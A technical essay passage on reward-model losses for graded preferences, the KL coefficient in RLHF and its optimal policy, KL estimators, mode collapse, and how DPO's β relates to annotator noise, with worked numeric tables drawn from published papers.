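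Meta dropped the margin term from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives "diminishing improvements after data scaling" as the reason. Annotators still graded their choices on four levels, but Meta kept only the pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better", so a margin would have only two grades to distinguish. Lambert notes that most developers still reduce graded comparisons to chosen and rejected, and that there is no standard way to use the strength of preference.

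### Weighting the loss

A developer can also multiply the loss by the grade instead of subtracting the grade inside it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested this at Nvidia on a dataset that graded each preference as 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). They sent most pairs to three to five annotators and averaged the three most similar answers. They then removed pairs whose answers were widely spread or whose average rounded to zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

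Their weighted loss is −m log σ(d), which has the same effect as including a pair m times. They call m a "margin term" here too, although it no longer shifts the gap. Readers of a paper that lists margins have to check whether they are inside the logarithm, where they shift the gap, or outside it, where they weight the loss.

Wang and colleagues calculated the losses for several cases. These are the ones in which annotators found the chosen response much better, so that m = 3:

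| Model's reward gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

They worry that the high margin loss in the second row could lead the model away from a correct prediction. But the margin loss always pushes a pair's own gap upward, so any harm would have to come through its effect on other pairs. At a gap of −3, the weighted loss is almost three times as steep as the margin loss (2.86 against 1.00). At a gap of 3, it is less than a third as steep (0.14 against 0.50). Compared with a margin, weighting therefore puts more of the training signal on strongly graded pairs that the model gets wrong and less on those it already gets right.

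The two losses also handle disagreement between annotators differently. Suppose 70% of annotators find A slightly better than B, while 30% find B much better. With weights of 1 and 3, A gets 0.7 units of support and B gets 0.9, so the reward gap that minimizes the loss is −0.25, in favor of B. With margins of 1 and 3, that gap is about 1.31, in favor of A. A margin can raise the size of the gradient from a single label to 1 at most, so a minority's strong preferences can hardly make up for its smaller numbers. Weighting can make the reward reflect a strongly held minority preference, provided that annotators mean the same thing by "much better".

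On the RewardBench benchmark, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, Wang and colleagues' models scored as follows:

| Starting point | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Weighting was the best option both times. The helpfulness model alone scored 93.0, and adding margins did not improve on it. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss, which makes it less likely that weighting did best only because it produces larger updates. But they picked the best of up to four saved versions of each model by its RewardBench score, so differences of around a point aren't strong evidence.

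### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "A was better" with a probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, attribute this approach to Gunter and colleagues and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four grades. For a label with probability q, the loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The two probabilities sum to 1, and the four grades have finite target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The loss reduces any gap above its target, which a margin never does.

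Soft labels can be measured from how often annotators agree. If a second annotator agrees with "slightly better" judgments 75% of the time, 0.75 is a reasonable estimate of how often other people would make the same choice, and the loss approximates the one that many labels per pair would give. If the developer picks the soft labels by hand, they are just another way of setting target gaps.

Softening labels with measured probabilities can still count the same noise twice. If 70% of annotators prefer A and the loss softens every label to 0.75, the effective share for A is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%. The next table compares this loss with the others when every label on the pair has the same grade.

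| Loss | Setting | Best gap at 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 0.85 |
| Margin | m = 1 | 1.43 |
| Weighted | weight of 3 | 0.85 |
| Soft label | q = 0.75 | 0.41 |

A constant weight leaves the best gap alone because it multiplies the votes on both sides equally.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick margins, weights and soft labels by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the possible reward gaps into intervals, one per grade, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the rewards. The probability of each grade is a difference between two logistic functions, like the expression for "slightly better" above, so the probabilities sum to 1. In the symmetric version, "A is much better" and "B is much better" have thresholds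 of equal size.

The thresholds have the same scale problem as the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls inside the interval for its grade, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the number grows, so there is no finite best solution. They add a penalty on the squared thresholds to prevent this. Because the penalty helps determine the thresholds' absolute size, their relative positions are better evidence about annotators than their absolute size. The penalty doesn't directly limit reward gaps in the top grade, so a network that can fit a top-grade pair separately can keep widening its gap.

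They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on two reward-model benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table averages the overall scores from the six combinations and counts how often each method came first.

| Method | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average | Best result, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
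| Weighted | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Symmetric learned thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |

A variant that penalizes each violated threshold separately won the remaining comparison. Learned thresholds did best overall, but not consistently. With Mistral-7B, weighting scored highest on RewardBench for both datasets. Weighting beat margins on RewardBench but lost to them on RM-Bench.

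Another experiment is more informative about what the reward gaps mean. Afsharrad and colleagues froze reward models trained with the older losses, then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. They used the thresholds to predict the annotators' grades on a seven-point scale for 448 test pairs.

| Training loss | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Soft label | 12.9% | 47.8% |
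| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Learned thresholds | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Random guessing among seven grades would be right 14% of the time, so the gaps produced by training with graded margins were barely better than chance at identifying the exact grade. The comparison may understate how well the older losses can perform, because Afsharrad and colleagues trained every model for eight passes through the data. Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models overfitted this kind of data after a single pass, and overfitting inflates the gaps on training pairs.

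Learned thresholds also worked well under a consistent change in how annotators used the scale. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. They explain that the thresholds absorb the shift, as parameters describing annotators should. A hand-picked margin can't adjust to such a shift.

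Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model's mistakes are less confident, but their evidence depends on the scale of the rewards. On RewardBench pairs that the models ranked wrongly, the average size of the reward gap was 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for learned thresholds. Each figure is in that model's own reward units, and penalizing thresholds tends to keep rewards small. A fair comparison would divide these gaps by the typical size of each model's gaps. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, fell from 433 to 282.

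*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* grades single responses instead of pairs. The reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the probability of preferring A is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Ties count for neither response, so the two preference probabilities can again sum to less than 1. If each response is equally likely to get any of ten ratings, each wins 45% of the time and they tie 10% of the time.

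### Margins that don't come from annotators

Some margins come from a model instead of a person. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) first had GPT-4 grade pairs on a four-level scale much like Meta's. Margins based on these grades raised test accuracy on HH, a public preference dataset, from 60.8% to 61.7%. The margins add new information about the pairs, but that information reflects GPT-4's judgment.

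Their second method uses no grades, only the annotators' binary labels. The margin is the average reward gap in the current batch of training pairs, and it applies only to pairs whose gap is below that average. If training treats the average as a constant at each step, each of these pairs gets a push of more than 0.5. The margin grows with the gaps, so the push doesn't fade as it does in the ordinary loss.

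*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes the margin from the probabilities the reward model assigns to the two responses when it is used to generate text. The margin is large when the chosen response is much more probable than the rejected one, and negative when the rejected response is more probable. The paper interprets it as the model's confidence in the label. A negative margin weakens the pressure to score the chosen response higher, so labels that conflict with the model's probabilities have less influence on training. This may filter out labeling mistakes, but it would also filter out correct labels that reflect something the model hasn't yet learned. The full method ranked preferences 13% better than a Bradley–Terry model, but it also used extra training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone.

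When a margin is based on human grades, the annotators' grades determine which pairs get larger margins, and the developer chooses how large those margins are. A constant margin, such as SimPO's γ, is the same for every pair. Shuffling the graded margins among the pairs, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times, would separate the effect of the grades from the effect of the margins' size. If a reward model trained with shuffled margins is just as accurate, the benefit came from larger rewards or stronger updates. If its accuracy falls to that of a model trained without a margin, the benefit came from the grades.

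## The KL coefficient in reinforcement learning

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how λ would affect the policy if training reached the optimum. Trained models differ from that optimum in several ways.

### The optimal policy

The objective averages r − λ(log π − log π_ref) over the policy's own responses. To find the policy that maximizes it, define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/λ) / Z,

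where Z adds up π_ref · exp(r/λ) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = λ(log π\* − log π_ref + log Z). When this replaces r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique best policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same derivation and also starts from a desired distribution to find a reward that makes it optimal. That reward is positive for outputs that the reference policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

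Z disappears from the ratio between two responses:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/λ).

Only the reward gap divided by λ matters here, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt has no effect, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A λ of 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a λ of 1 with rewards between 0 and 10. The scale of a reward model's outputs depends on annotator noise, margins and length of training, so the same λ can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

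Reward normalization changes the scale again. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the KL penalty is applied outside this calculation, the division rescales only the reward, and the effective coefficient becomes λ times the standard deviation. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.1 when 1% are. The penalty is therefore about five times weaker relative to the reward on the harder prompt, and its relative strength changes as the model improves.

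### Tempering the evidence

Korbak and colleagues derive their Bayesian reading of this formula by supposing that a response is "optimal" with probability exp(r), which requires every reward to be zero or negative. With the reference policy as the prior, the posterior distribution of responses, given that they are optimal, is proportional to π_ref · exp(r). For example, if r is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are inoffensive. Reinforcement learning then searches for the closest distribution to this posterior that the network can represent, which is called variational inference. This view distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the target.

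The Bayesian derivation sets λ to 1, and Korbak and colleagues remark that rescaling the reward can account for any other value. For a general λ, the posterior is proportional to π_ref · exp(r)^(1/λ). Statisticians call this tempering the evidence. A λ of 0.1 counts the evidence ten times, as if ten independent observations had agreed, and a λ of 4 counts it as a quarter of an observation.

The exponent on the prior is one for every value of λ, so λ sets the strength of the prior only relative to the reward. A response that is ten times less likely than another under the reference policy needs 2.3λ more reward to become equally likely, so a high λ makes the prior harder to overcome. Lowering λ does not flatten the prior itself, because responses with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy.

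An untempered posterior requires λ = 1 and a calibrated reward, meaning one whose differences between responses are real log-likelihood ratios. A Bradley–Terry reward model is calibrated in this sense for a pair of responses if it has matched the annotators' percentages. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, the reward difference is 0.85, and exp(0.85) gives the odds of 7 to 3. With a margin or an overfitted reward model, the difference would no longer match the annotators' odds.

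The table shows how often the optimal policy produces A if A and B are the only possible responses. The annotators' split is 70–30 in every cell.

| λ | Reference policy gives A 50% | Reference policy gives A 10% | Reference policy gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 11% | 91% |
| 1 | 70% | 21% | 95% |
| 0.28 | 95% | 70% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99.998% |

With λ = 1 and a reference policy that favors B, the policy produces A only 21% of the time, although most annotators prefer A. This is the correct posterior for someone who accepts the reference policy as a prior and counts the annotators' split as one piece of evidence. With λ = 0.1, the policy almost always produces A, whichever response the reference policy favored. The annotators' split is the same in both cases, so the near-certainty comes from the developer's choice of λ rather than from the annotators' confidence.

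### Preference matching and preference collapse

A developer might want the policy to produce A 70% of the time, as often as annotators prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching. In the table, it requires a λ of 1 for the even reference policy and about 0.28 for the one that favors B. No positive λ works for the reference policy that already gives A 90% of the time, because A's higher reward pushes its probability further above 70%. A single λ can therefore match preferences across prompts only if the reference policy is uniform and λ is 1.

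Xiao and colleagues prove that preference matching requires a different penalty, which adds −log π(y|x) to the reward, up to terms that don't affect the result. The average of this term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that a KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus if the reference distribution is uniform. In Bayesian terms, preference matching replaces the language model's prior with one that gives every string of text equal probability.

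This causes trouble in practice because most strings of text are gibberish. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term where the reference probability is at least a threshold α and the usual KL term elsewhere. Setting α to 1 gives standard RLHF.

When the reference policy strongly favors one of two responses, standard RLHF can leave the other with almost no probability, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the cause, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a response whose log-probability under the reference policy is 20 lower than the other's. Even with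 λ = 0.1, the optimal policy would choose the preferred response over the other only about once in 100,000 times.

Comparing the probabilities of exact texts can exaggerate the problem. A policy can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability, and the chance that a user sees the opinion is the sum of those probabilities. A fair test of whether minority opinions disappear would group responses by meaning before comparing probabilities.

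Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained policy's choice probabilities on a pair and those of the reward model, so zero would be a perfect match. They used a public preference dataset of 112,000 training examples, split among initial fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

| Model | λ | Standard RLHF | Best conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
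| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |

The conditional version matched the reward model more closely every time, but the paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41% come from different coefficients, λ = 1 for Llama and λ = 0.1 for OPT. At λ = 0.1, the improvement for Llama is 13%. Rows with different λ also have different targets, because Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by λ and use the result as the target. A divergence of 1.57 is still far from zero, although in theory the match should be exact on responses above the threshold.

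With λ = 1 and α = 0.3, the conditional version also lengthened Llama's responses, from an average of 108 tokens under standard RLHF to 254, and lowered the reported entropy from 1.05 to 0.79. The lower entropy is surprising because the method is built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the model on responses above the threshold.

Matching the annotators' split makes sense if it reflects real differences between users, but it would also reproduce labeling mistakes. Korbak and colleagues concede that for tasks like translation, it can be reasonable to care only about the best output. But they argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

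### When the objective itself favors one answer

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern from preferences to variety in general. A "mode" here is a cluster of similar good responses, and mode collapse means that a policy produces responses from only one cluster when several are available. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the optimal policy is itself concentrated, so a better algorithm would only reach it more reliably. Many researchers instead blame the training algorithm for the collapse.

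They give two reasons, both of which follow from the probability ratio between two responses. First, a small λ turns small reward gaps into huge probability ratios. With λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of low regularization, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. Second, responses with equal rewards keep their reference ratio. If two correct solutions have reference probabilities of 20% and 0.2%, the first remains a hundred times as likely as the second at every λ.

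*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the policy can't collapse. It proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy for any positive λ. The proof is correct, but it counts any nonzero probability as avoiding collapse, which is a very weak definition. In the 70–30 example with an even reference policy and λ = 0.1, response B keeps a nonzero probability but appears about once in 4,800 samples.

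Changing the type of penalty doesn't solve the problem. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that using it as a penalty leads to a different optimal policy, which can also concentrate on one mode, despite forward KL's reputation for preserving variety. Xiao and colleagues prove a similar result for f-divergences, a broad family that includes both kinds of KL. At the optimum, the factor by which a response's probability changes depends only on its reward, so equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy.

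GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes a good response with high probability under the reference policy as an anchor. It then raises the rewards of less likely good responses so that all good responses are equally probable under the optimal policy. The bonus is λ times the difference in reference log-probability between the anchor and the less likely response. For the two correct solutions above, with λ = 0.1, it is 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. This cancels the effect of the prior among good responses, which changing λ can't do. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity without a loss of quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

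*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the reward term, with the KL penalty only opposing it. It divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so rare successes count for more. The KL penalty then no longer has to prevent collapse and can be used only to keep the policy near its reference.

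### Correct-or-incorrect rewards

For many math and coding tasks, a program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. The optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are then exp(1/λ) times the reference policy's. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates the λ that would raise a model's success rate to 90%. It is 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time, 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time, and infinite if it already succeeds 90% of the time. With λ fixed at 0.23, the optimal success rates for these three reference policies would be about 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Because the same λ leads to different success rates for different models, Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate and working out λ from it.

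As λ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong answer. For any positive λ, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference never exceeds −log of the original success rate, which is 2.3 nats for a prompt with a 10% success rate. A trained model that has drifted much further than this on such a prompt isn't at the optimum for any positive λ. When λ is exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, whether it gives a hundred different solutions or repeats one.

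This limit complicates GX-Chen and colleagues' account of lost diversity. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy has exactly as much variety among correct answers as the reference policy. If the reference policy strongly favors one solution, the optimal policy will too, but the objective doesn't make that bias worse. When training reduces the variety among correct answers below its original level, the cause must be something that keeps the model from reaching the optimum.

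Dymetman suggests that one such cause is the network's inability to represent the optimal policy. His toy example has three possible tokens and sequences of length three, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses the last token after seeing only the middle one, so it can't copy the first. It can be right every time only if each middle token always goes with the same outer token, which limits it to three of the nine correct sequences. When λ is small, accuracy matters more than variety, so the policy gives up most of the correct sequences. Real language models can see all earlier tokens, but Dymetman argues that spreading probability correctly over all valid answers is still much harder for them than memorizing a few.

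### Stopping before the optimum

Training also ends before the policy reaches its target. In the 70–30 example with a reference policy that favors B, a run with λ = 0.1 starts with A at 10% and would reach 99.8% if fully trained. If the developer stops it when A reaches 70%, it matches the annotators by coincidence, and its policy is the same as a fully trained run's with λ = 0.28. Readers therefore can't tell from the final policy alone which λ produced it. Xiao and colleagues object that early stopping can't remove the bias because the target remains biased. Early stopping could match preferences on one prompt, but other prompts would need different stopping times.

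Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues mention this result, but their Bayesian account doesn't explain it. The closed form produces the same curve in a simple case. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation d, the optimal policy gains d²/λ in reward at a divergence of d²/(2λ²), so the gain is d times the square root of twice the divergence. But this curve compares optimal policies at different values of λ, while Bai and colleagues tracked individual runs over time. The match suggests that a partly trained policy may resemble the optimal policy for a larger λ. Higher reward doesn't necessarily mean better responses, since a policy can also exploit errors in the reward model.

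### Estimating the penalty

Computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the policy generates. The simplest estimator, K1, is log π − log π_ref for the sampled token. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is π_ref divided by π. Suppose the policy gives two tokens 50% each, and the reference policy gives them 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14, the true divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

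Two estimators with the same average can still train a model differently. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the average gradient for each of the four combinations of estimator and method, then tested them by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems.

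| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | that of the intended KL penalty | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | biased | full or partial collapse |
| K3 in the loss | that of a forward KL penalty on each token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, λ has no effect on average. Raising it only adds noise, so a developer who increased λ to keep the model close to its reference could make training less stable without reducing drift. Putting K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, does restrain the policy, but it doesn't optimize the objective that leads to the closed form.

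Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss. At λ = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B trained with K1 scored 6% higher in relative terms on math tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were about 16% in math and 4% in the sciences. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also prefers K1, for a method that uses the KL of later tokens to assign credit to earlier ones. K1 can raise or lower a token's credit, whereas K3 is never negative and so always pushes towards a penalty. In the paper's tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reverse KL, the usual kind, did better than forward KL on math.

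It is therefore hard to interpret a reported λ without knowing which KL estimator was used, where it was placed and how the reward was normalized. Two papers that use λ = 0.1 may apply penalties of different strengths, or even of different kinds.

### Small coefficients and sweeps

Shah and colleagues tried λ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In both stable versions, lower values led to higher math scores, as the closed form predicts for a correct-or-incorrect reward. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, the optimal policy solves it 73% of the time with λ = 1, 97% with λ = 0.3 and almost 100% with λ = 0.05.

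Results like this encourage developers to make λ very small, and Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty entirely. But a tiny λ can still matter. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, using responses from older versions of the policy. Training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game was unstable without a KL penalty, and a λ of 0.005 stabilized it when they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. At the optimum, this λ would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^200, so it places practically no limit on accuracy. It must have helped by changing the updates during training, which supports interpreting λ as an optimization setting.

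Diversity gives a more direct test of the closed form. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph or planning meals under constraints. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. The diversity score is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. This score should equal the reference policy's at the optimum for any positive λ.

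Training reduced the diversity of solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B, across three training algorithms and five kinds of problems. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after training with one of the algorithms it did so for as few as 22. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to a feedback loop in which a solution that starts slightly ahead appears in more samples, receives more reinforcement and becomes more common still, while the others become too rare to learn from. With 16 samples per problem, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. A KL penalty estimated from the same samples also misses the solutions that don't appear in them.

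They then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B with a KL penalty, setting λ to 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They compared this with replay, their own method, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. Averaged over three kinds of problems, a larger λ preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. The closed form predicts the loss of accuracy, but it also predicts that diversity among correct answers won't depend on λ. The higher diversity at larger λ is therefore another effect on the training process rather than a property of the optimal policy.

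The results at λ = 0.3 varied greatly between problems:

| Problem type | Method | Diversity | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planning | KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Meal planning | Replay | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Algebra | KL penalty | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.04 | 0.82 |

A KL penalty can preserve solutions that the reference policy already produces, but it doesn't reward the model for making rare ones more common. In meal planning, the untrained model already had a diversity of 0.91, and a λ of 0.3 kept it there, consistent with the closed form. In algebra, the model trained with the same λ solved few problems. On graph coloring, no λ in the sweep matched replay's combination of accuracy and diversity.

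## What β means at the optimum of the DPO loss

The DPO coefficient β combines the KL coefficient λ and the annotator noise scale s. Most accounts of DPO set s to 1, so β appears to be the KL coefficient alone.

### Deriving β with the noise scale

Under a KL penalty with coefficient λ, the optimal policy satisfies r = λ(log π\* − log π_ref + log Z). Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels Z:

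r⁺ − r⁻ = λΔ.

Putting this reward gap into the Bradley–Terry probability gives

σ((r⁺ − r⁻)/s) = σ(λΔ/s) = σ(βΔ), with β = λ/s.

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Rafailov and colleagues derived it with s = 1, as did Raheja and Pochhi in their survey, so β appears to be the KL coefficient.

Kruzhilov keeps s in the derivation and points out that the loss depends only on the ratio β = λ/s. If λ is 0.1 and s is 1, β is 0.1. If λ is 0.4 and s is 4, β is also 0.1, and training produces the same model. A developer therefore can't use a sweep over β to distinguish a change in annotator noise from a change in the KL coefficient. To interpret β as either one, the developer has to get the other from outside the loss, for example by fixing the units of reward and estimating s from repeated labels.

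Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy whenever a finite best-fitting reward exists and RLHF uses it, even if annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators' preferences are cyclic, β still converts fitted reward gaps into log-ratio gaps, but s no longer describes how any annotator behaves.

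### The optimum for one pair

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, and let Δ be the log-ratio gap in favor of A. The average loss is

−p log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) log σ(−βΔ),

which is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

| Share preferring A | Best Δ at β = 0.01 | Best Δ at β = 0.1 | Best Δ at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
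| 60% | 41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 85 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 220 | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 460 | 46.0 | 9.2 |

When 70% of annotators prefer A to B, a β of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 5 compared with the reference policy, and a β of 0.1 multiplies them by about 4,800. The annotators' agreement, p, is the same in both cases, but β changes how far the policy moves in response. The implicit reward gap, βΔ, is 0.85 at either setting. The lowest possible loss is also the same, 0.61, so the loss can't be used to choose the right β.

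At this optimum, β works as the strength of a prior, since doubling it halves the movement away from the reference policy. But the formula covers only the responses that annotators compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses, of which annotators compared only two. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the probability of the third free. Their example uses a different loss, but the same is true of DPO. Two policies can therefore have the same Δ on every training pair but very different KL divergences from the reference policy.

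### Should β rise or fall with noisy labels?

Suppose A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, and a developer wants the policy that RLHF would produce with λ = 0.1. That policy has Δ = 2/0.1 = 20. The table shows what DPO does as the annotators' noise changes.

| Noise scale s | Share choosing A | Best Δ with β fixed at 0.1 | β = λ/s | Best Δ with that β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 40 | 0.2 | 20 |
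| 1 | 88% | 20 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 73% | 10 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 4 | 62% | 5 | 0.025 | 20 |

When s doubles from 1 to 2, the votes move closer to even, and Δ falls from 20 to 10 without any change to β. The model moves half as far from the reference policy, as if the developer had doubled λ. If β is part of a likelihood, this is an error, because the true reward gap is still 2. Lowering β to 0.05 corrects it by restoring Δ to 20. This agrees with the idea that confident annotators should get a higher β. The higher β keeps their more lopsided votes from moving the policy further than the developer intended, but it doesn't make the model learn more from them.

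Common practical advice is the reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a β of 0.2 as a conservative setting for noisy data, and 0.01 only for extremely clean data. With s = 2, a β of 0.2 gives a Δ of 5, a quarter of the value the likelihood reading implies.

A lower β keeps the policy from reacting too weakly to a real difference between the responses, provided the votes measure p accurately. They can do so if each pair has many labels or the network learns from many similar pairs. With only five labels per pair, the majority favors the worse response 1.4% of the time when s is 1 and 12% of the time when s is 2. If A is the better response but gets only two of the five votes, the best Δ is −8.1 at a β of 0.05 and −2.0 at a β of 0.2. A higher β therefore limits how much the policy learns from wrong majorities, but it also shrinks the movement on pairs with correct ones.

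The right direction therefore depends partly on how much data there is and why annotators chose B. Restoring Δ to 20 makes sense if the 27% who chose B made mistakes, but not if they really prefer B. Minority shares of this size are realistic, since *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. It also cites a study in which a 10% increase in noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

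*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that the best β falls as the reference policy's training data gets noisier, and that 0.01 beats 0.1 at the highest noise level. The noise came from low-quality responses written by an unrefined GPT-2 model, and the researchers left the preference pairs unchanged. The result supports reading β as the strength of a prior, since a worse reference policy deserves less weight, but it doesn't show how to set β when preference labels are flipped.

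*β-DPO* (2024) varies the quality gap between the two responses instead. A low β worked well when the responses were close in quality, which the paper attributes to the size of the training updates, but it risked overfitting when one response was clearly better. The paper proposes adjusting β to the data. The formula for the optimum helps explain the overfitting, because a nearly unanimous pair already has a large logit(p), and dividing it by a small β makes Δ very large.

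### When β sets no limit

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share of labels favoring the chosen response is 100%. The logit of 100% is infinite, and dividing it by β still gives infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal DPO policy then never produces the rejected response, however large β is. This can happen even when the true preference is far from unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, five labels will all favor A about a third of the time.

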